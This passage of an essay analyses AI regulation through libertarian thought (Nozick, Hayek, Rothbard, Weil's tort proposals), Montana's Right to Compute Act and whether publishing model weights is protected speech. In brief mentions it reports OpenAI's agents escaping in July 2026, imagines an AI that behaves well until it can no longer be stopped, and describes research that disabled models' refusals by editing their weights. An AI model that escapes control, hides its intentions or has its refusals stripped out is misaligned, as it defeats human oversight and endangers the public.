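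Another of Nozick's distinctions would treat the laboratory differently from the textbook. If a country is spinning a roulette wheel that has a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of war on its neighbour, the neighbour may attack first in self-defence. But the neighbour may not attack a country merely for growing stronger, even if the chance of an eventual war is the same, because that war would require a further wrong decision. Nozick tentatively concludes that the state shouldn't forbid an act that is harmless unless someone later decides to do wrong. This principle would protect publishing the plans of banks' alarm systems, for example.

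Publishing model weights that could be misused is like publishing the alarm plans, because someone else must decide to commit the crime. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable agent is like the roulette wheel, because harm could follow without anyone making another wrong decision. Nozick's principle therefore gives a stronger reason to stop a dangerous training run at a large company than to stop a volunteer from publishing a model that criminals might misuse. Open-source advocates should welcome this conclusion, but the alarm plans could at most lead to some bank robberies, and a society that tolerates their publication could still refuse to tolerate the publication of instructions for making a pandemic virus.

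### Can the courts handle it?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argues that whether lawsuits control a risk better than regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

AI developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to prefer lawsuits to regulation. Lawsuits are also often cheaper to administer, because courts spend money only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to check every developer. This advantage is small if there are only a few frontier developers to check. The chance that those responsible will escape a suit is a reason to prefer regulation, especially for open models, because investigators may never find out which model an attacker used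 or who modified it.

The biggest difficulty is that a firm may be unable to pay the damages it might owe. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A firm with $10 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion of harm bears at most 1% of it. Suppose a safety measure would cost this firm $500 million and reduce the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would save society an expected $5 billion but save the firm only $50 million, so a firm that cared only about money wouldn't pay for it. A developer worth $1 trillion has much more to lose, but most of that value is the price of its shares, which would collapse in the disaster and leave little for the victims.

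Nozick would remove one cause of the problem by denying corporations limited liability towards people who never agreed to deal with them. He expected corporations in his minimal state to buy insurance as a result. This is a consistent libertarian position, because limited liability towards strangers is a privilege that the state grants. Making shareholders personally liable would greatly increase the amount victims could recover, but not to $10 trillion, and no payment can compensate people who have died.

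Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the most developed answer. He would begin with strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that the law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that a developer can still pay for, to charge it for the catastrophe it risked.

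Suppose, for example, that releasing a model creates a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose it also creates a 10% chance of a minor accident with the same cause. If the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happens, the developer expects to pay 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe. By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), Weil also wanted compulsory liability insurance that rises with a model's dangerous abilities.

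This approach is ingenious, and it lets developers choose their own precautions. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, which regulators don't know either. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that developers might prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore impose heavy damages only where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

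A more basic limit, which Weil concedes, is that liability is unlikely to deter catastrophes that usually come without near misses. Examples would be an AI that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, or a biological attack that succeeded on the first attempt. Rothbard's followers could accept strict liability, but they would have to reject the extra $1 billion because it punishes a risk rather than an invasion.

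In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that regulation should fill the gaps left by liability, against three writers who wanted courts mainly as a stopgap. Shavell's second paper of 1984, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, suggests that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little to set the right standards and liability deters too little when firms may escape suit or run out of money. So although lawsuits can't deter the largest and most sudden harms, that doesn't justify replacing them with a licensing agency.

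### The state is dangerous too

The economist Friedrich Hayek worried most about the form that state power takes. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wanted governments to act under general rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people could foresee what officials would do and plan accordingly. He wrote that banning certain poisonous substances is compatible with a competitive economy. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he also accepted licences for people who sell poisons or firearms, provided that everyone who meets the stated conditions has a right to a licence and can enforce that right in an independent court.

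Hayek's test permits licensing, but not by an AI agency that grants licences at its own discretion. However, the clearest rules are the worst at identifying dangerous models. A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. A test of dangerous abilities is more relevant, but somebody has to judge the results. A published test with a fixed pass mark and a right of appeal would come closest to what Hayek wanted, although developers might learn to pass it without making their models safer.

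Rothbard asked who protects people from the protector, and considered the risk of state tyranny far greater than the risks the state was supposed to remove. There is plenty of historical evidence for his concern. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Other scholars think his figure is too high, but even half of it would be a catastrophe. In a 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan guessed that a world totalitarian government had a 5% chance of arising in the next thousand years and lasting a thousand more. He warned that fear of other disasters could help to create one.

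These arguments are strong objections to some measures but barely apply to others. A register of large training runs gives a government little information it couldn't already get. Control over every advanced chip would give it much more power, particularly if it exempted its own army and intelligence agencies. A law with that exemption might only move the dangerous work into government laboratories like the one in Sverdlovsk. If the law reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point but raised the chance of an equally terrible dictatorship by two, a liberal should oppose it.

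But doing nothing now could give the state more power later. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI disaster that killed many more people would probably lead to much harsher laws, written in a panic. Someone who fears the state therefore has a reason to support narrow precautions early.

Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a historical argument for some state power. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, he says he used to be a hardcore libertarian but changed his mind when he learned that property rights and the rule of law came partly from states growing stronger after feudalism. He imagines a world in which everyone suddenly has x-ray glasses. People could get used to having no privacy, put copper in their walls, or let the government confiscate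 the glasses and keep them for itself. Hammond expects a mixture of all three, and thinks AI will force similar choices because it strengthens both individuals and the state.

### What each view permits

None of the four thinkers wrote about modern AI law, so the table infers their answers from what they said about other dangers.

| Measure | Mill | Nozick | Hayek | Rothbard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
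| Strict liability for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register of large training runs | Yes | Yes, if the risk is serious | Yes | No |
| Licence for anyone who passes a published test | Only if a register isn't enough | Yes, if the risk is serious | Yes | No |
| Licence at officials' discretion | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Ban on publishing dangerous weights | Only if honest uses are negligible | Doubtful, if the danger is misuse | Only under a general rule | No |

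Living libertarians are just as divided. Thierer opposes general licensing. Broughel is sceptical of a new AI agency and praises companies' own safety efforts, but accepts that long-term existential risks will probably need special and "potentially more aggressive solutions". Dean Ball, who came to AI policy from the free-market Mercatus Center, opposed SB 1047. In October 2024, however, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Time* magazine that frontier developers should disclose new abilities, publish their safety arguments and protect whistleblowers, a proposal close to Mill's register.

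Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has described himself as a libertarian, goes much further than any of them. In *Time* in March 2023, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He and Thierer both start from a presumption of liberty, but Yudkowsky believes that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely kill everyone. On that assumption, even Nozick would let the people at risk stop it from being built.

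## Is there a right to compute, and what do the new laws protect?

Since 2025, free-market groups in the United States have tried to turn the philosophical presumption of liberty into state law under the name "right to compute". Under such a law, anyone could own a computer and use it for lawful purposes, and the government would have to justify any limits. Montana passed the first such law in April 2025, and by early December 2026 no other state appears to have followed.

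### Property, expression and privacy

Supporters derive the right to compute from the older rights to property, free expression and privacy. They argue that a computer is property, so its owner may use it without asking permission. People write, draw and program with computers, so a government that controls the machines also controls expression. People also keep their letters and notes about their health on their computers, and officials can't enforce a rule about what runs at home without inspecting those computers.

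In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, compares the computer to the abacus and the slide rule as an aid to thinking. The First Amendment protected speech before anyone imagined the internet, and he argues that a right-to-compute law likewise confirms that existing rights apply to new tools rather than creating a new right.

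The argument from property supports a presumption that people may compute freely, but not immunity from regulation. In most American states you need a licence to drive on a public road but not on your own farm. Running a model on a disconnected machine at home is like driving on the farm, and running an agent on the internet is like driving on the road. The comparison fails for a model that might escape by itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The argument from privacy is strong for a laptop but weak for a data centre with 100,000 chips.

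The right to compute is a freedom from government interference, not a claim to be given compute. Nvidia may still refuse to sell you a chip, OpenAI may close your account, and no state has to build a supercomputer for its universities. Libertarians prefer this, because taxpayers would have to pay for any compute people could claim. Open-source advocates have more reason to be dissatisfied, because a student with a laptop would have the same right as a company with a million chips, but only the company could use it to train a frontier model.

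### Montana's law, clause by clause

Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, sponsored the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212, which passed on 16 April 2025 according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025). The act's main provision requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording comes from strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law. The government must prove that its goal is vital and that no milder measure would achieve it, and it often loses.

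The sentence also describes restrictions on computing as something "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". That may just be the legislature's opinion of all such restrictions. The Act's findings support this reading because they apply the test to "any restrictions". But a court could treat the phrase as a condition, so that a challenger would first have to prove a violation of property or speech rights. The Act would then add little, because Montana's courts already apply strict scrutiny to laws that infringe the fundamental rights in the state constitution.

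The broad definition of "computational resources" covers any tool, digital or analogue, that helps people process, store or transmit information, and it lists hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. It includes chips and model weights and, read literally, filing cabinets.

The Act covers owning and using these resources but doesn't mention selling them or giving them away. It would clearly apply to a ban on running an open-weight model, but it might not apply to a ban on publishing one unless a court decided that uploading a file is a way of using a computer. Developers who give models away may therefore have to rely on federal free-speech law.

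The Act covers licensing because it applies to permits, tests and conditions as well as outright bans. It binds the state, its agencies, counties and cities, but not the federal government. No state law can override federal law, and under one clause the Act does not attempt to. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, its ban on possession would still apply in Montana.

The legislature listed four examples of a compelling interest:

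- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk-management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping nuisances, in the common-law sense, that data centres create.

The list is open-ended. It doesn't include biological weapons or runaway agents, but the preamble states that industry leaders believe some uses of powerful computers pose a high risk to public health and safety. A court seems very unlikely to decide that preventing a pandemic isn't compelling enough.

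The Act imposes one safety duty. Anyone who lets a "critical" AI system control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. The original bill required "shutdown capabilities" instead. Legislators replaced that phrase, but it still appears beside its replacement on the last page of the final bill, and LegiScan's summary still describes the earlier version.

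The change matters a great deal in an emergency, because an operator with a shutdown capability can cut off a system that is damaging the power grid, but a policy alone doesn't give the operator that ability. The operator may write the policy after switching the system on, no agency has to read it, and the Act sets no penalty for failing to write one. Barkley and Chinault, also writing for the Abundance Institute, say that such laws often require human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure and that Montana's "does exactly this", but the final text contains no such requirement.

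### The model bill and its fate

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators and companies together to draft model bills, adopted its own version, the *Right to Compute Act*, on 11 August 2025. The act repeats Montana's test and four of its eight definitions nearly word for word, but leaves out the safety duty. A state that passed it could still require risk policies for critical infrastructure, because these policies remain on the list of compelling interests, but would need another law to do so.

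Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* lists similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. New Hampshire had already considered a stronger measure, CACR 6, introduced in January 2025, which would have amended the state constitution so that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026). HB 1124, a bill for an ordinary statute, got further, with votes in the House in March and the Senate in May. It ended in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026).

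Like Montana's law, Ohio's HB 392 combines a right to compute with risk policies for critical infrastructure. The bill is still in a House committee, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The session ends in December, and Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that the state's AI bills would probably miss that deadline.

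### Does a statute protect individuals?

Freedom of speech is valuable mainly because the legislature can't override it, even when the speaker is hated. Montana's right to compute is an ordinary statute, so any later legislature can repeal it or pass a law that conflicts with it. The legislature found that the state constitution already contains the right, but courts decide what the constitution means. CACR 6, New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment, would have bound later legislatures.

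This objection is right about repeal, but a statute can still constrain later laws until it is repealed. The federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 is also an ordinary statute that requires strict scrutiny, and one of its clauses extends it to later federal laws unless they explicitly opt out. In 2014 the Supreme Court used it to excuse Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops whose owners had religious objections, from a rule that its staff insurance must cover certain contraceptives. That rule came from a health law Congress had passed in 2010 without opting out. Montana's Act would be much stronger with such a clause, but it has none, so a court would probably let a later and more specific licensing law prevail.

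Critics also call the word "lawful" circular. If the Act protects only lawful computing, the state could make unlicensed training unlawful and then deny that the Act protects it. This is probably a drafting fault that a court could repair by asking whether the developer's purpose, such as medical research, is lawful apart from the challenged restriction. Judges usually avoid readings that leave a statute with no effect.

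A third complaint is that these laws mostly let state legislatures restrain everyone else in government. The Montana Legislature's *2-10-204. Right to compute, MCA* (2025) places the right in a chapter on "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property", and Ohio's bill would restrain only state agencies and local governments. The Local Solutions Support Center opposes state limits on local power and sees corporate interests behind the bills. Leslie Zellers of the center told Route Fifty that a right to compute ends where there are legitimate reasons for regulation, such as protecting elderly people from scams. Montana's law lists fraud as a compelling interest, so her example doesn't work against it, but the complaint about who loses power is accurate.

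Defenders reply that the burden of proof itself matters. American courts usually uphold an economic regulation if they can think of any reasonable basis for it, so challengers nearly always lose. Under Montana's Act, the government has to produce evidence. This could matter for AI even though the legislature can change its mind, because a licensing law would probably leave the tests, exemptions and exact threshold to an agency, and a small company could make the agency defend each of them. The James Madison Institute essay similarly presents the right as an extra barrier that regulation can still overcome if the reason is good enough.

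Barkley and Chinault give a less convincing example, in which officials tell a family that its home server is too powerful to run without approval. They say that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, was a step toward this. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Even at a generous 10^15 useful operations a second, a home machine would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. Barkley and Chinault concede that the bill targeted only the largest developers, but object to the precedent.

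The family has more to fear from rules about running models that somebody else trained, such as the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on possession. But that bill is federal, so a state right to compute would not protect the family from it.

### Data centres

The first disputes under the Act have been about data centres. In Yellowstone County, Montana, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two thirds of county voters approve any such project. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, quotes the chair of the county commission: "We don't know what we have the power to do." The doubt came partly from the Act, but according to News From The States, the county's lawyers also worried about *Treasure County v. Edlund*, a recent case in which the Montana Supreme Court struck down a citizens'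 initiative on wind farms because it exceeded the county's zoning powers.

CubCloud AI, a local company, filed what appears to be the first lawsuit to rely on the Act, against the city of Missoula on 4 November 2026. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reported that the city had adopted an ordinance in October to close what its staff called a "loophole". The old zoning rules allowed computing equipment that took up less than half of a facility, and CubCloud's took up about 20%, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, not how much floor space it takes up. According to the Flathead Beacon, city officials had said that data centres could go only in heavy industrial areas, and that the city had none.

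CubCloud's lawyers, from the libertarian Goldwater Institute, argue that the ordinance serves no compelling interest and isn't narrowly tailored. Dave Roland of the institute says the city targets data centres "because it considers them the wrong type of business" (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city attorney told reporters the city would defend the ordinance once the company served the suit.

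CubCloud has a good argument that the city's restriction is broader than necessary. If the problem is noise or power use, the city could limit those directly without stopping a small company from expanding. The city could answer that zoning controls where a company puts its computers, not whether it may own them, but that answer is weak if no site in the city is available.

An older state law gives the city a better argument. The Montana Legislature's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets, MCA* (2025) expressly forbids cities and counties to keep cryptocurrency miners out of industrial zones. Missoula County had required miners to offset their power use with new renewable energy, but under the state law the city would have to allow mining in certain districts, the Missoula Current reported. The city can point out that legislators knew how to override zoning when they wanted to, and that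 the Right to Compute Act never mentions zoning. But the Act covers ordinances, and legislators would probably not have made an exception for nuisances caused by data centres if they thought the Act didn't affect data centres.

Developers elsewhere have fought local bans without any right to compute. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year moratorium in early May 2026 by three votes to two. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued, arguing that Texas counties have no power to impose such a pause and that this one had destroyed the value of its purchase rights. The county repealed the moratorium about a month later and adopted a review process instead, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). Montana's Act may make such suits easier to win, but property owners could already bring them.

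Public opinion has moved against data-centre developers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted about 473 state and federal data-centre bills in 2026. Only 11% offered new or larger incentives to build, compared with 32% in his earlier survey. The Spokane City Council (2026) stopped accepting permit applications for new data centres for a year, and Maine's legislature passed a state moratorium, which the governor vetoed. Bernard, who tracks these bills for an environmental group, found almost no fear of AI itself in the state proposals, which deal mainly with the centres as physical installations, especially their demand for electricity. A ruling for CubCloud would therefore settle little about AI safety, though it would show how much evidence Montana's courts expect from a government that restricts computing.

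### How a licence might fare in court

Suppose a Montana agency, relying on general powers in an older law, required a licence for every training run above 10^26 operations. A developer who wanted to train without a licence could invoke the Act.

The agency would probably lose any argument that the Act doesn't apply, because the definition of government actions includes permits and training models is an intended use of AI chips. The definition also protects an owner's "invitees", which might cover a company that rents chips in somebody else's data centre. If the court read the awkward phrase about infringement as a condition, the developer would also have to show that the licence violated property or speech rights, and could lose the case on that point.

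Otherwise the agency would have to justify the licence. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, but the word "demonstrably" means the agency would need evidence that training runs of this size create such a danger. The escape of OpenAI's agents would be stronger evidence than a survey of researchers' opinions.

Tailoring would be the agency's biggest problem. The developer would point to milder measures, such as a register, compulsory safety tests or insurance. The agency could correctly reply that a register can't stop a dangerous run, but it would still have to defend using a compute threshold, which is a poor guide to danger.

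A state licence is also easier to avoid than a national one. The developer could train the same model across the border in Idaho, and people in Montana would face almost the same risk. The agency would have to show that its restriction was necessary despite this.

A blanket licence would therefore probably fail. A narrower one might survive if it applied only after a published test had found a specific dangerous ability, and if it gave the agency a short deadline. The table gives the likely result for other measures. These predictions are based on the Act's wording because no court appears to have interpreted it yet.

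| Measure | Does Montana's Act apply? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agency register of large training runs | Probably | Survives if the duties are light |
| Agency ban on running certain open models at home | Yes | Fails without strong evidence of danger |
| Agency ban on publishing weights | Unclear | Depends on whether publishing counts as use |
| Licence that a later state law clearly requires | Only weakly | The later law prevails |
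| Federal licence or ban | No | The Act is no defence |

The Act gives the strongest protection against agencies and towns, but most of the proposals that alarm its supporters, including Altman's licensing agency and the Sanders-Casar bill, are federal. A developer would need a right in the US Constitution to challenge those.

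## Is publishing model weights protected speech?

Unlike a state right-to-compute law, the First Amendment binds the federal government. It forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", so a developer facing a federal licence requirement or ban would argue that publishing weights is speech. No US court appears to have decided whether it is. The nearest precedents concern encryption programs, software that unlocks DVDs and files for 3D-printed guns. The judges in those cases disagreed about how to treat text that also makes a machine work.

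### How source code became speech

Programmers write source code in languages such as Python, which other programmers can read. A program then translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros that the computer runs and hardly anyone reads.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the method, a mathematical paper about it and the source code, and to discuss them at conferences and in classrooms. American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Bernstein had to submit his ideas for government review, register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a page by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented him. He applied in 1992, and the State Department refused because it considered Snuffle a "munition", according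 to the Los Angeles Times' *Government Is Dealt Blow on Encryption Code Restraints*.

Bernstein sued and won, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld his win 2–1 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion held that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a government order or permit rule that stops expression before it is published. She reasoned that the rules made scientists get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to explain ideas and check one another's work, and it gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool.

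The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules a few months later, and the rehearing never took place. The opinion that people usually cite for "code is speech" therefore has no legal force, although it has influenced other judges.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They said what the code can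 do matters later, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had less success. He posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued him under a copyright statute that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that code can be speech when one programmer sends it to another, even as object code, but that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech. It upheld the ban because the statute restricted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not the information a reader could get from the code.

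### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns. In 2013 the State Department ordered it to take down its plans for a plastic pistol, under the same arms-export law that Bernstein had fought. The company sued, and the libertarian Cato Institute filed a supporting brief defending Americans' right to share open-source technical information. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let the company post the files while the case continued, because nobody could recall them if the government later won. The court didn't decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (von Sohsten, 2026), the Justice Department had recommended settling because it expected to lose on First Amendment grounds.

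That year New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, other than a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled on the company's challenge. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel that code can be speech, but that courts can't assume it is, because all code does something. The challenger must show that the particular use of code that the law restricts communicates ideas. Courts decide this by looking at the code's technical form, how people use it, who is sending it to whom, what it is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

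Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, because a score can't carry out a task that expresses nothing. She also rejected the company's claim that its files were speech just because they contained information. Aeronautical charts contain information too, but courts treat them as products, like compasses. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one but is still a crime.

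Defense Distributed lost because it didn't explain in its complaint what its files did. It grouped designs for gun parts with plain text about firearms law, which the New Jersey statute doesn't cover. The trial judge had invited the company to add details, but it declined. So the Third Circuit never decided whether the files were speech or whether the statute was a prior restraint.

In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the ruling contradicts *Junger* because it uses the code's function to decide whether the First Amendment applies at all, not just whether a restriction is justified. They also report that a federal judge in Florida adopted the new test within two weeks. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense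 Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and by early December the Court hadn't said whether it would hear the case.

### Why weights may not be speech

Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, gives the clearest argument against protection. He argues that code is speech only when people use it to communicate with each other, much as they use ordinary language or mathematical notation, and that people don't use weights that way. Someone who knows a little Python can follow a toy model's source code, but even an expert who looks at its weights sees only a list of numbers. People mainly use weights to make a computer run the model.

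Rozenshtein anticipates the reply that weights are scientific data. The raw output of a seismograph is just as hard to read, and the First Amendment may well protect someone who publishes it. He answers that a seismograph's output describes an earthquake, whereas weights mainly form part of the instructions to a machine.

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion about weights but not about all AI software. They want frontier models to require government approval and looked for policies that courts would uphold. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them and universities teach many of them. They compare weights to object code. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, similarly classify sharing weights as conduct.

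This argument is strong when a company releases a model to millions of people who only want to run it, but weaker for research. Scientists do study weights, using software. In 2024, for example, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that each model's refusal of harmful requests depended largely on a single direction in its internal calculations. They could switch off the refusals by editing the weights. Other researchers need the weights to check a result like this.

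Weights also differ from object code in a way that helps the developer's case. If the government bans the object code of an ordinary program, its author can still publish the source code and explain every idea in it. A trained model has no equivalent source code, because its training code, which may be only a few thousand lines long, doesn't contain what the model learned. The weights are the only complete record of what it learned.

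Kerr would reply that the same is true of a padlock. The best way to learn how a lock works is to take one apart, but that doesn't give locksmiths a free-speech right to hand out locks. His point defeats the claim that weights are always speech, but not the case of a researcher who can show a court that particular people used particular weights to test a published claim. The Third Circuit asked for that kind of evidence, and Defense Distributed refused to supply it. But a legislature could meet most of the researcher's objection by letting qualified researchers share weights among themselves.

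### Why restricting them may still restrict speech

In June 2026 EFF restated the case for protection under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech". It was objecting to an order that barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's closed models. It argued mainly that people increasingly need these tools to speak, so a government that takes them away restricts their speech. That argument also applies to publishing weights, though EFF was only defending access to closed models. EFF accepted that the real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. It didn't address the Third Circuit's ruling of four months earlier.

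This argument doesn't require weights to be speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, even though paper and ink aren't speech. Newspapers must still follow general laws, such as ordinary sales taxes and fire codes. A court would have to decide whether a law on weights singles out a tool of expression or regulates a dangerous product that people also use to write.

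Rozenshtein concedes that the government couldn't justify banning the sale of a video game by arguing that its object code isn't speech, and that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. But he replies that most people use closed models such as ChatGPT and never need the weights. That answer depends on closed models remaining freely available, so it would fail if the government restricted them too. It also doesn't work for a journalist who can't let a company read her notes, or for anyone whose subject the company's filters block.

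The right to receive information leads to a similar argument. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the American addressees' right to receive the material, not on the foreign senders' rights. Americans who download Chinese open-weight models could make the same claim, but they would still have to show that weights are speech rather than a functional product, or rely on the argument about tools.

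Rozenshtein allows one more exception, for someone who publishes weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply to the protest, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

### What the government would have to prove

If publishing weights isn't speech, the government needs only a reasonable basis for restricting it and would almost certainly win. If publishing them is speech but the law targets what the model does, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, as in Corley's case. Under that test, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict much more speech than necessary. If the law depends on the content of the model's output, courts apply strict scrutiny, the test that Montana's legislature copied.

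A compute threshold would probably face only intermediate scrutiny, because it applies regardless of what a model says. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen depends on the model's answers, and Mark and Scher accept that a court might apply strict scrutiny to it. This leaves lawmakers with an awkward choice, because the threshold is easier to defend as content-neutral but is a less accurate guide to danger.

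Mark and Scher think restrictions on publishing weights could survive even strict scrutiny if they targeted narrowly defined dangers. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid a charity from teaching two terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. By analogy, they argue, the government could stop a developer from giving terrorists a model that helps with biological weapons. But the Court stressed that Congress had banned only help coordinated with the groups and that anyone could still speak independently. A developer who posts weights publicly isn't coordinating with anyone, so the precedent is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest.

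A developer who persuaded a court that weights are speech could still lose, as Corley did after winning the same argument about computer code. But under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to produce evidence that the harm is real and that its rule would materially reduce it. The second point would be hard to prove if people could still download an equally capable foreign model.

### Would a licence be a prior restraint?

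Requiring a licence to release model weights is a prior restraint if the weights are speech, but not if they are only a product, like a drug. Courts sometimes allow licensing of speech, but only with the safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films. The board had to decide quickly and prove that a film was unlawful, and a court had to be able to review the decision promptly. The judges in *Bernstein* applied the same principles to the export rules, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press article *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

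The burden of proof would be a serious problem for the licensing proposals. Under the drug-approval model that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, the applicant must show that the product is safe, whereas a government that restricts speech must show that the speech is unsafe. A licensing law could satisfy most of the *Freedman* rules with a short deadline, published criteria and a right of appeal, but courts might still strike it down if it kept the burden on the developer.

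Courts review neutral permit rules less strictly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit requirement for large gatherings in city parks without demanding all of these safeguards, because the city wasn't judging what people would say there. Officials still had to follow clear standards, and their decisions had to be open to court review. Mark and Scher hope that safety tests will count as neutral because their purpose is to prevent dangerous conduct. For the reason given above, that is more plausible for a compute threshold than for a test of the model's answers.

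A developer might eventually win the right to publish weights but gain little from it. The Fifth Circuit kept the gun files offline because a release can't be undone, and that reasoning applies just as well to weights. Defense Distributed has been in court with New Jersey since 2018, and a frontier model would be worth very little after eight years.

Secrecy orders on research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher considered a scheme that would classify AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research, and concluded that enforcing it against publishers would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unlawful. The Nixon administration lost when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and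 irreparable damage" before a court could forbid it.

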